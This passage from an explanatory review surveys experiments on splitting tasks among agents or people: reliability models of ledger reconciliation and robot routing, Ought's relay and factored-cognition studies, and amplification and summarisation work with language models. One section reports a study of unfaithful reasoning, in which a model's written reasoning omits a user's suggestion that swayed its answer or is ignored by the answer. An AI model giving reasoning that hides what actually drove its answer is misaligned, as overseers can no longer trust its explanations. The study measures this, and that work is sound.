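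The team needs an accurate selector to outperform a single agent. If the selector picks the right answer only 90 per cent of the time, the team is slightly less reliable than one agent at every step, and this disadvantage compounds too. The team also makes three times as many calls. The formula holds only if the team's members make independent mistakes, but copies of one model tend to make correlated ones.

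More importantly, every member of the team in this proof attempts the whole of every step, so the gain comes from redundancy rather than from splitting the task. Anchan and Sen point out that people often cite the theorem as a result about decomposition, even though it shows little about that.

They also asked when N attempts would do better than one agent that thinks N times as long, which uses the same budget. Repeated attempts can't remove the errors they share, and some errors persist however long one agent thinks, so when N is large the better option is the one that leaves fewer errors. For example, suppose each attempt fails 5.5 per cent of the time and the correlation between attempts is 0.12. Voting can reduce the failure rate to about 0.7 per cent if the shared errors come from occasional cases where all attempts give the same result. Other patterns of shared error with the same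 correlation could leave a failure rate as high as 3.1 per cent.

### A ledger with 100 transactions

According to Anchan and Sen, the proofs reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions. The proofs that favour one agent penalise the team for information lost in messages, whereas the proof that favours the team includes no handoffs and no penalty for extra calls. All of them assume that an agent is as reliable with a long context as with a short one. In Anchan and Sen's own model, an agent's reliability can fall as its context fills up, and the team incurs a penalty for each handoff.

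The running example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. The job succeeds only if every step is right, so the steps' probabilities of success multiply. Adding logarithms is easier, so the model measures losses in nats. A step that succeeds with probability s has a loss of −ln s nats, and a job with a total loss of G nats succeeds with probability e⁻ᴳ. A loss of 0.01 nats corresponds to a failure rate of about 1 per cent.

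Anchan and Sen assume that a step costs 0.002 nats plus 0.000005 for each token in view. At step t a single agent has 1,000 + 400t tokens in view, so the step costs

0.007 + 0.002t.

A team could give each step to a fresh agent that starts from a 300-token summary. With only 1,700 tokens in view, the agent loses 0.0105 nats, plus an assumed 0.02 for information the summary omits, for a total of 0.0305. The first step needs no summary, so its loss is 0.009 nats.

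From step 12 onwards, each step costs the single agent more than it would cost a fresh agent including the handoff. The team is still behind at that point because it has already paid for ten handoffs that weren't worth it. For a job of L steps, the single agent's total loss minus the team's is

(L − 1)(0.001L − 0.0215),

which is positive from L = 22. If each handoff cost 0.05 nats instead, the crossover would be at 52 steps. If reliability didn't depend on the length of the context at all, the team would never catch up, in agreement with Tran and Kiela.

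Handing over after every transaction is too often. In a long job, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/a), where h is the cost of a handoff and a is the amount by which each step raises the cost of the next. Here that is √(0.04/0.002), or 4.5. The same assumptions give these chances of finishing the whole ledger correctly:

| Transactions | One agent | New agent every step | New agent every five steps |
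|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16% |

The team overtakes the single agent at eight transactions when each team member handles five steps, compared with 22 when each handles one. Someone who tested only single-step agents on a 15-step job would therefore wrongly conclude that it was too short to divide.

In this model, a single agent that clears its context after every five transactions, keeping only a summary, gets exactly the same results as the team. The model also limits success on very long jobs. After a hundred handoffs that each lose 0.02 nats, the chance of success is at most about 14 per cent. A system that completed a million-step puzzle avoided this loss by passing on the puzzle's complete state instead of a summary.

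### What happened when the ledger was real

Anchan and Sen chose plausible numbers for that example, then measured the real ones for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The ledgers contained deposits, withdrawals, fees and holds. Some entries released a hold or reversed a payment from three to twelve steps earlier. They gave only the earlier entry's reference number, so the agent had to get the amount from its context or a note. In the divided version, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions.

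The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7 per cent with fewer than 2,000 tokens in its context to 71 per cent with more than 36,000. To measure what a handoff loses, Anchan and Sen ran twelve transactions once and the next five twice, first in the same conversation and then from a note. Agents that started from a note made mistakes on 2.0 per cent of steps, against 5.2 per cent for those that continued the conversation. After allowing for the shorter context that a note gives, the researchers estimated that a handoff still lost 0.036 nats. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the measurement doesn't establish that the notes lost anything.

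These figures put the model's predicted crossover at 10 transactions, and resampling the data gave a range of 6 to 27. The researchers compared the two systems on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. The table shows how often each system got every step right. It excludes fees because one wrong balance makes all later fees wrong.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Five steps per agent, predicted | Five steps per agent, observed |
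|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The divided system beat the single agent at all three lengths, including when the researchers counted only whether the final balance was right. Every prediction was within nine percentage points of the result. That is good for such a simple model, but less impressive for long ledgers, where both rates are close to zero. The researchers settled some details of the analysis only after all the runs were complete. They also tested no ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so they never observed the single agent winning, which is half of what the model predicts.

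The budgets were only partly equal. Both systems had the same allowance per step, but the notes did not count toward it, and at 20 transactions the divided system generated twice as many tokens as the single agent. At 100 transactions the two generated about the same number, but the single agent processed ten times as much input because it reread its growing conversation at every step.

Whether splitting a task helps can depend on what counts as a failure. In a smaller experiment with the same model, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text in front of arithmetic problems. The share of wrong answers hardly changed, from 5.5 to 6 per cent, so by that measure a fresh context wouldn't help. But the model had also been told to put its answer on a specially marked line, and the share of replies without that line rose from zero to 25.5 per cent. Splitting the work could therefore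 help if a program reads only the marked line.

### When pieces affect one another in both directions

A ledger is a chain in which each step affects only later ones, but the parts of an aircraft or the routes of robots sharing a floor constrain one another, and improving one can make another worse. *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) develops a theory for such mutually constrained tasks.

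In their scheme, each agent owns one part of a shared solution and looks for a better version while the other parts stay fixed. A correction added to the agent's own goal accounts for how its changes would affect the rest. A verifier scores every proposal on the whole solution. The coordinator then accepts a group of proposals that can't interfere with one another, and the next round begins.

Let Δ₀ be how far the initial solution is from the best possible one. After K rounds, the expected gap is at most

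(1 − α)ᴷ Δ₀ + (B/α)[1 − (1 − α)ᴷ], where α = μq/κ.

- μ describes the task. The improvements that agents could make by changing one part at a time must add up to at least this fraction of the remaining gap.
- q is the share of the available improvement that an agent finds in its turn.
- κ is the number of groups needed to keep apart all the parts that might interfere. It is 1 if the parts are independent, and equals the number of parts if each can affect every other.
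- B reflects errors in the corrections.

If the corrections are exact, B is zero and the gap shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per round on average. If they aren't, the guaranteed bound on the gap stops shrinking at B/α. Longer private work can't remove this limit, because the agents would be working toward slightly wrong goals.

Ilin and Richtárik tested the scheme on robot routing with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family. Nine robots had to cross a 16-by-16 grid without hitting walls or one another, and each of three agents planned routes for three robots. The penalty was 100 points for a collision and one point for each time step before a robot arrived. If two robots are about to meet in a doorway, the correction gives one agent a penalty of 100 points for moving now and one point for waiting, so the agent has a reason to wait that it would otherwise lack.

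The team found collision-free plans in all 40 runs on two maps. A single agent planning for all nine robots did so in 39 runs, but its plans were less efficient. On the first map, they averaged 12 points from the optimum, compared with 6 for the team. Three single agents working in parallel were faster than the team but failed in 3 of their 40 runs. Without corrections, the team avoided collisions in only 2 of 20 runs. Its agents planned their own robots' routes well, and on the first map every remaining collision was between robots belonging to different agents.

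In this task any agent's robots can collide with any other's, so κ is 3, and the coordinator may accept only one agent's proposal per round. The first map gave μ = 0.43 and q = 0.66, so α is about 0.095. If the corrections were exact, the guaranteed gap would halve every seven rounds. But proposals that could interfere often don't. When the coordinator tested every combination of proposals and accepted the best, it lost so little that κ was effectively about 1.2, which brings the halving time below three rounds. Search time fell by about 30 per cent. Merging all proposals without a check did not reliably increase speed and sometimes made the plan worse.

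Coupling also fell during the work. In the first round on the first map, 34 of 58 pairs of useful proposals conflicted. Once the plan was free of collisions, usually at most one agent had an improvement to offer, so proposals rarely conflicted. A manager who judged the task by its first round would overestimate the coordination it needed later.

The bound held in every round, but the researchers calculated its constants from recorded runs, using exact solvers that could find the best routes. It is therefore more useful for explaining the team's progress afterwards than for predicting it. The bound was also loose on a larger task with 18 robots, where with κ = 3 it ended at 396 points, while the average plan was 13 points from the optimum.

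Ilin and Richtárik also calculated how long agents should work before they synchronise. When the overhead of synchronising is small, the best length is proportional to the square root of that overhead, like the number of transactions per agent in the ledger model. If the overhead of a meeting or handoff quadruples, people should work about twice as long between meetings or handoffs.

### What the models take for granted

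In all of these models, the task is already divided. The ledger is a list of transactions, and the researchers assigned three robots to each agent. None of the formulas includes the work of finding a good division. A poor division can also leave agents stuck with a solution that improves only if two of them change their parts together. Ilin and Richtárik's theorem assumes this doesn't happen, but it does in software when engineers need to change an interface that two modules share, since changing either module alone breaks the program.

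The handoffs were unusually easy too. No ledger entry referred back more than twelve steps, and every note listed the last twelve transactions, so whoever designed the notes knew what the next agent would need. Research notes are more prone to the loss that Harth called the translation problem. That loss may grow as the material gets harder, whereas Anchan and Sen assume a constant penalty for each handoff.

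Checking is easy in a routing problem because a program can score any complete plan exactly, but nobody can score a legal strategy or a theory of a disease that way. The basic ledger model includes no checking and treats every mistake as fatal, although people often notice mistakes and correct them. Anchan and Sen add a verifier that catches some errors, but they had no measurements of how many it would catch.

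Solvers' abilities are fixed in these models, but training can change them. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) compares training one model on a whole task with training several agents on its parts. In Anchan and Sen's summary, the agents need fewer examples if their subtasks are independent, but if the subtasks depend on each other, errors spread and add a penalty that grows with the square of the number of agents. For the independent case, one experiment joins two unrelated mathematics problems. For the dependent case, one agent writes out the reasoning for a problem and another gives the final answer.

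Measurements of more kinds of work could fill some of these gaps, but a general formula is still far off. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) fitted a statistical model to a large set of controlled comparisons, but the model accounts for only 37 per cent of the variation in performance. Anchan and Sen could measure their constants in under half an hour for about ten dollars because a program can generate as many similar ledgers as needed. But a team starting a five-year research project can't run the first few months a hundred times to find out how much is lost at each handoff.

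## Experiments with groups of people

Ten-minute puzzles are much easier to repeat than five-year projects, and researchers can use them to study what happens when people who each see a fragment of a problem try to solve it together. Ought ran the most direct tests of factored cognition between 2018 and 2020. Participants first tried to solve problems by splitting them into pieces, and later tried to judge other people's answers the same way.

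### Ten minutes each on a puzzle

The first experiment was a relay, a format suggested by Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors. From September to November 2018, volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that require both mathematical insight and some code. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player saw only the puzzle, and had a document for notes and an editor for code. After ten minutes a new player took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when someone found the answer, which the website could confirm.

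According to *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. A volunteer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Ought (2018), a report written at the time with slightly different totals, counted 281 turns, or an average of about seven turns and 70 minutes of work per puzzle. Many relays therefore stopped after about as much work as a single person would have needed, so the low success rate is weak evidence of what they could have done with more time.

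The longest relay is more informative. Its 41 players spent almost seven hours on a puzzle about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9, with neighbouring digits differing by one. They made substantial progress, but one line of their program failed to mark a number's first digit as present, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Most players could not understand a program of that size and find the mistake in their ten minutes.

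One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried, with no clear next step. Reading it sometimes took the whole ten minutes. The player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained job. On a puzzle about prime numbers, for example, the predecessor asked for a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which the player could write without understanding the rest. The test is a module in Parnas's sense, because the other players only need to know what it does. Looking for a mistake was harder to hand over, since it often required understanding both the puzzle and the program.

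Players found some remedies, such as labelling notes that others could skip, writing tests for finished parts and keeping a list of next steps. Some spent their turns tidying up. According to Ought, a relay does well when players try to improve the next player's position instead of solving as much as they can themselves. People usually needed several attempts to learn this, and most volunteers worked on only a few puzzles.

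Better notes might not always help. Goldhaber and Evans compared the relay with an experiment called *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, in which people took turns improving how they used a tool and could tell the next person only a limited amount. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too early. A handoff that loses nothing can therefore still do harm by passing on a bad idea.

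Goldhaber and Evans had not rigorously compared relays of inexperienced players with one person working alone, so they concluded only that the relays are probably less efficient. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so a relay might have failed because its players lacked skill rather than because the work was divided. Goldhaber, who led the project, later said that it had not been particularly informative about the larger question. He could not tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software had caused the difficulties.

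### Reading questions split into a tree

Late in 2018, Ought also held seven one-hour online sessions in which people split questions into a tree of subquestions. Seven to ten people took part in each session, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety group) and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading questions from the SAT, a test for admission to American universities. Participants saw one question at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could either answer it or write subquestions for others.

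The group took at least one or two hours to answer reading questions that one person can answer in five to ten minutes, so participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted. They spent some of the extra time on coordination. Ought had planned for people to assign the work, but this was harder than expected, so software did it instead. The group also had to agree on small matters, such as whether people should return unused time for others to use.

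Ought thought that the 90-second limit made participants work frantically and might make the problem harder than necessary. It began to favour limits on text, for example letting each participant read and write at most 400 characters. It also introduced "oracles", participants who had read the whole passage and had unlimited time. They answered the subquestions that a group could clearly have split further, so that everyone else could work on the doubtful ones. This saves a lot of time, but a tree completed with oracles is weaker evidence, because it depends on someone having correctly judged which subquestions were easy to split.

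Ought called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the group could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but doubted that the sessions had reached the hardest part of the problem. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, acknowledged that the participants in its early experiments knew the research and its purpose. Such a group would probably do better than most people, which makes the slow progress more striking.

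### Checking an expert's answer

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people split up a task to having them split up the job of checking an answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Tasks of any interesting complexity had required extremely large trees, and checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Ought also saw no point in using a tree to reproduce answers that experts can already give.

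In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read all of it each gave an answer, one honest and the other wrong but plausible. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts answered each question, and a different judge, who could also ask further questions, decided which answer was honest. The experts could not lie about the review's exact wording or about where in the review a quotation came from.

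By October 2019, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. One tree ran for more than two months without producing a final choice, although 22 people had worked through 195 assignments. More than 60 participants were together contributing over 150 hours a week, so labour was not especially scarce. To address this, Ought let the two experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest to each other, much as a debate follows a single branch.

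Ought had expected participants to discover good strategies for asking questions as they tried to win. Many of their strategies suited only music reviews under these rules, and Ought's own staff also struggled to think of better ones. Christiano and William Saunders proposed that judges always begin by asking the experts which procedure to use for choosing between their answers, then follow it. Another proposal was for the experts to write a complete argument in a standard format, so that judges would only have to check it. Ought didn't consider any of the proposals sufficient on its own, and concluded that a few people would have to work on strategies full-time.

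These difficulties fit Harth's suspicion that finding a decomposition is most of the work. The participants had a clear goal, regular practice and experts to question, but still struggled to decide what to ask.

### One step of an argument

Ought (2020) then tested the judges without requiring them to ask questions. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert also wrote an argument for the claim, made up of subclaims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

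Each participant judged one step without seeing the review or the other steps. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, and others estimated how likely one subclaim was given the quotations. Other participants judged simpler versions that showed either the claim alone or the claim with a few quotations. At least four people judged each step, and Ought collected 2,722 judgements.

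An argument passed only if all its steps passed. After seeing the data, Ought chose for each version how to combine people's estimates and how high the combined estimate had to be to pass. It aimed to pass as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80 per cent of the passing claims true.

| What the judges saw | True claims that passed | False claims that passed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
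| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been correct 51 per cent of the time. The quotations therefore helped, but splitting the argument into subclaims added little. Ought said its results did not show whether the last two versions differed significantly. Judges who assessed a main claim from its subclaims could also read more supporting text than those who saw only quotations, which gave the subclaim version a small advantage.

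The result also depended heavily on how Ought combined the estimates, because people disagreed widely about the same step. For arguments with subclaims, three settings gave accuracies of 67, 59 and 55 per cent. The setting in the table is close to taking the lowest estimate anyone gave, so one sceptical judge could reject a whole argument.

Requiring every step to pass makes longer arguments for true claims much more likely to fail. The arguments with subclaims had 4.2 steps on average. If each step in an argument for a true claim passed independently with the same probability, a probability of 81 per cent would explain why 10 of 24 passed, since 0.81^4.2 is about 0.41. At that rate, a true claim with a 20-step argument would pass less than 2 per cent of the time. Ought hoped that arguments with five levels would eventually let judges assess a wider range of claims, but that would require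 much more reliable judgements or a rule that tolerates some errors, as stable decompositions do in debate.

Ought examined nine false claims that passed at one of the settings. In eight cases, the judges, seeing only one step, had failed to notice that some necessary evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, and no subclaim connected the excitement to the politics. The second expert couldn't point out this gap because they could reply only with quotations.

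In another case, an argument quoted the words "kids" and "brats" to support the claim that a film was about high-school activists. The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college. This was clear from the whole review, which might be 5,000 characters long, but it was hard to show in a 200-character quotation. The same limit caused some true claims to fail. One critic expressed approval of a film through a long description, but no single sentence in it revealed much about the film's quality. Six of the 12 true claims that failed at this setting had evidence too indirect or ambiguous for a short argument.

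Ought concluded that judges who see one step at a time can identify some bad arguments, but that the method was brittle even for arguments with one to five steps. It expected larger trees and written objections to help. It warned that its employees had written the claims and arguments and had chosen claims that suited two levels of argument. The claims also stayed close to the text, so the experiment provides little evidence about harder inferences. Ought's list of its factored cognition work includes no larger version of this experiment, and the later items on it are tools for language models.

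### Whether more people would have helped

Supporters of amplification had not expected the relay to succeed. Before anyone had played, Shah considered a Project Euler puzzle that asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to form exactly five cubes. Shlegeris thought he could probably solve it alone in five hours. Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long, or over 250 hours (1,500 turns). He was more hopeful about puzzles that take one person 45 minutes. After seeing the results, he thought the players could have done much better if they had agreed beforehand on how to work, though he wasn't very confident of this.

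Shah learned little from the failures because, in his view, Ought chose tasks where success would be a strong reason to trust factored cognition, but failure would not show that it couldn't work. Ought never expected to employ enough people for a very large tree. It hoped to reach that size by automating steps that people had already carried out.

Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, showed that this is possible in a simple case. He worked through two short expressions in a minimal programming language by asking and answering questions, while software recorded each step. The software could then evaluate every other expression in the language without further help. A few answers from people can therefore be enough for an enormous tree if the same steps keep recurring. Steps can be reused much less often in interpreting film reviews, because a quotation that answers one question rarely answers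 another.

If a small group's failure is little evidence about how a vast tree would perform, so is its success. Shah's argument also doesn't explain how extra workers would correct the mistakes in the film-review experiment. More judges would have caught the error about the banned film only if one of them had thought to ask exactly what pleased the reviewer.

### Problems that someone has already split

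Psychologists have tested more directly how much of a problem's difficulty lies in finding its parts. In *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence* (2017), Duncan, Chylinski and colleagues took standard test problems for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and presented them already split into their parts. The problems became "trivially easy", according to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a research institute in Cambridge. The researchers concluded that these tests measure how well people can organise a problem into separate parts that are easy to solve.

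A typical problem in such a test shows a grid of figures with one missing. Suppose that shape, shading and size each follow their own rule and have four possible values. There are 64 possible figures, but a person who considers one feature at a time only has to choose among four values, three times. This resembles Simon's defective safe, where a burglar could set each dial separately. But the person taking the test has to notice that the features are separate, whereas the burglar can see the dials.

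The experiment supports Harth's view that a good decomposition can be most of the solution. It also suggests that, in practice, one person who is good at decomposing problems could prepare work for many others. But it doesn't show that weaker solvers could succeed without that person.

Test problems are also unusually easy to split. Their designers build them from separate rules, so they always divide cleanly into simple parts. A team investigating a disease doesn't know whether its problem divides cleanly. Even if it does, a subtask such as measuring a protein in living tissue can still be extremely difficult.

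### From ten minutes to months of expert work

Very short turns exaggerate the share of time lost to handing work over. If a newcomer needs ten minutes to read the notes, a ten-minute turn leaves no time for the problem. A scientist who needs two weeks to take over a project and then works on it for two years spends about 2 per cent of that time catching up. Professionals also get to know their colleagues and develop shared habits, whereas most relay players worked with strangers and stopped after a few turns. The slowdown in Ought's experiments is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much handovers would slow a research team.

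In other ways the experiments were easier than research. Project Euler could confirm a correct answer, and the SAT questions had an answer key. The 41 relay players knew they had not solved their puzzle, but a group analysing a clinical trial could make a similar mistake and publish a wrong result that nobody outside the group could detect. Expert work also depends on knowledge that takes years to acquire, and questions that a person can answer in ten minutes hardly test whether notes can pass on that knowledge.

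The kinds of mistakes are more likely to carry over to expert work than their frequency. A person who sees only part of an argument can overlook missing evidence whether it concerns a film or a medicine, and a newcomer can inherit an error after ten minutes or ten months. To measure how often experts make these mistakes, researchers would have to give the same long problems to divided teams and to individuals. If each problem takes one person a month, comparing 20 teams with 20 individuals would require 40 months of expert labour even if dividing the work added no overhead.

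## Experiments that train or supervise models through subquestions

Because a model can practise on millions of questions, researchers can use models to run the whole loop of amplification and distillation, which would take volunteers too long. Christiano and his co-authors published the first such experiment in 2018, while Ought's volunteers were still passing puzzles to one another. In nearly all the work up to 2023, the researchers already knew a way to split the task. Their experiments test whether a model can learn from the pieces and whether people can supervise it through them, but provide little evidence about whether anyone could have found the split in the first place.

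### Five puzzles with a known split

Christiano and colleagues tested their loop on five kinds of puzzle: applying a permutation many times, evaluating chains of variable definitions, summing a function over all inputs that match a pattern, finding shortest paths in a network, and finding the label of a point's group. H′, the model that learns to split questions for the answering model X, imitated a short program instead of a person.

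A permutation σ rearranges a set of items. Suppose it sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 8, 8 to 6, and 6 back to 1. Write σᵏ(x) for the item you reach by starting at x and applying σ k times. The program split these questions in half:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

To find σ⁶(1), the program queries X for σ³(1). If X correctly returns 7, the program queries it for σ³(7), receives 8, and returns 8. The program can look up single applications of σ, so it can compute squares and cubes without X. Once X has learned these, the program can use X to compute powers 4 to 7. X then learns those, which lets the program compute powers 8 to 15, and so on up to 63.

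The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification used 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, depending on the puzzle. If a person did the splitting at two minutes a call, 24,000 calls would take 800 hours, while supplying ten million answers at the same rate would take over 300,000 hours. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls than their puzzles did.

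Errors spread up the levels, as the theory predicts, but the loop still worked. This was partly because the puzzles became harder only when X matched at least 85 per cent of the answers in its training data.

The shortest-path puzzle shows that the loop can use a split that would be useless on its own. To find the first step from x to y, the program queries X with that same question, compares X's suggestion with another candidate, often a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever is closer to y. Copies that followed this rule without learning would pass the question down forever, like the endless chain of Hughs, but learning from each comparison makes X's next suggestion slightly better.

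Christiano and colleagues said that their experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The program's splits were correct by design, and X always saw the entire puzzle, so no solver had to work with only part of it. Christiano and colleagues expected that real tasks would also need fewer examples, because splitting a question with X's help is easier than answering it alone. That may be true of work that people already know how to divide, but splitting can be easier than answering and still be hard, and Ought's participants found it very hard.

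### Summarising novels

Book summarisation was a more realistic test because no program could score the summaries, so people judged them. Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3, which could take in at most 2,048 tokens at a time, while the novels in their training set averaged over 100,000 words. A fixed rule cut the text into passages, and each round of summarising shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. At a factor of seven, three rounds reduce 100,000 words to about 290.

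Labellers first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then picked the better of two summaries by the model, which took a third as long as writing one, and the model learned to produce the kind they preferred. Because every subtask was to summarise a page or two of text, training on the opening part of each tree of subtasks worked about as well as training on the whole tree.

For the final test, two labellers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rated summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on more than 5 per cent of its summaries and 5 on more than 15 per cent. Some human-written summaries received the same scores, but the model's were much worse on average. Its summaries of whole books also scored well below its work on any single level of the tree, because each level added its own errors to those from the levels below.

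The *Pride and Prejudice* tree contained one such error. In one passage, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage. A labeller on the next level would not have noticed, because labellers compared each summary only with the text the model had received, which now included the mistaken summary. People could trace a statement down the tree to the original passage, but only a person who already suspected the statement would have had reason to do so.

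Other information was lost even when every summary was accurate. If two characters come to resent each other through dozens of small slights, each slight may be too minor to mention in its chapter's summary, so the resentment never appears in the summary of the whole book. In a detective story, the summary of the second chapter may omit a detail that doesn't seem important until the last. Wu and colleagues thought that training a model to choose how to split books might help with some of these problems, but not with themes spread thinly across the whole text. The finished summaries often read like lists of events.

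### Questions about clinical trials

Ought returned to decomposition with language models in place of volunteers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought's developers improved Elicit, a research assistant that answers questions about scientific papers. The developers start with a simple split, run it on papers with known correct answers, find the step that fails, and improve or split that step. They repeat this until the results are good enough or the budget runs out.

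One task was to decide whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, to describe the placebo. Elicit's existing method answered from the paragraph it ranked as most relevant. It misclassified 14 trials, and in every case it had missed the paragraph that most clearly mentioned the placebo. The developers tried two remedies. The first followed the steps of their own reasoning: list the groups in the trial, describe each, then decide whether one of them received a placebo. The second asked the question of every paragraph and combined the answers. Together, the two remedies raised accuracy from 71 to 98 per cent on 48 held-out cases, with almost all of the improvement coming from the second.

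Accuracy in describing the placebo rose from 25 to 65 per cent, but on only 20 cases, so the gain is eight more correct answers. Accuracy also rose from 53 to 70 per cent on how well participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38 to 69 per cent on questions about papers in language processing.

Extra steps didn't always help. On the question about keeping to treatment, better selection of paragraphs brought accuracy to 61 per cent, but adding a step that removed unnecessary paragraphs reduced it to 54. A list of keywords such as "placebo" and "open-label" classified 94 per cent of the trials correctly, almost as many as the full decomposition, although it described only 10 per cent of the placebos correctly. Reppert and colleagues acknowledged that most of their gains came from helping the model use a long document, and newer models can read a whole paper at once. Their method also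 depends on knowing the right answers while developing the decomposition, and people don't have those answers for the problems that amplification is meant for.

### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

The reasoning a model writes out may have little to do with its answer, which would make the model harder to supervise than it seems. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether subquestions help with this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). They had an early version of Claude answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions in three ways. In the first, the model reasoned step by step. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them in the same context. In the third, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context that did not contain the original question.

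For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model generates separate subquestions about when each band formed. A fresh copy of the model given only "When was the band Paramore formed?" has no information about which answer the user is hoping for.

The researchers tested whether the model ignores its reasoning by inserting a mistake into the reasoning and checking whether the final answer changed. They also tested whether the reasoning leaves out things that affect the answer. For this, they had the user suggest a wrong answer and checked whether accuracy fell without the reasoning mentioning the suggestion.

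| | Step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Using separate contexts therefore lowered accuracy by about four percentage points and more than halved the effect of a wrong suggestion. The model was most easily misled when it wrote and answered the subquestions in one context, so subquestions alone were not enough to reduce that effect. The suggestion still had some influence with separate contexts, because the copies of the model that chose the subquestions and combined the answers saw it. Part of the lost accuracy may come from subquestions that made no sense without the original question. The model sometimes repeated one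 of these and still got no useful answer.

The test with inserted mistakes is harder to interpret because a model that corrects for a mistake will keep its answer, which lowers its score. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also cautioned that nobody could observe the model's actual reasoning to check their measures, and that they had tested only one model on four sets of questions.

### Models that choose their own splits

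All the models in these experiments are several generations old. More recent work gives the model far more control over how a task is split. One motive is that amplification as first proposed depends on people to divide tasks, and *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) describes this as hard to scale to complex work.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a system that resembles Christiano's recipe with an external memory. An input of up to millions of tokens is stored as a variable in a programming environment, and the model receives only the input's length and a short extract. The model writes programs that search the text, split it up, call further models on the pieces and store their answers in other variables. A loop of a few lines can start thousands of calls, so the model doesn't have to write out each subquestion. With greater recursion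 depth, the models it calls can do the same.

The table shows GPT-5's results, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the subquestions. Scores are percentages except in the last row, where the score combines how many of the correct items the system found with how many of the items it returned were correct.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Text in a variable, no calls | One level of calls | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
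| Questions about a body of code | 24 | 58 | 62 | 58 |
| Questions that draw on 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91 | 92 |
| Classify every line, then combine the results | 44 | 36 | 56 | 58 |
| Find all pairs of entries that meet a condition | 0.1 | 44 | 58 | 76 |

In the first two tasks, most of the improvement came from keeping the text outside the model's context. The thousand documents did not fit into GPT-5's context, and a few searches could find the relevant ones. Calling other models mattered more in the last two tasks, where the answer depends on nearly every line and a program cannot classify a line by its keywords alone. These tasks are also the easiest to divide, since a separate call can handle each line or pair.

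More recursion could also lower accuracy. With Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, accuracy on the questions about code fell from 66 per cent without calls to 44 per cent with three levels of calls. Zhang and colleagues attributed the drop to programming errors, which the model made often and had more chances to make with each extra level.

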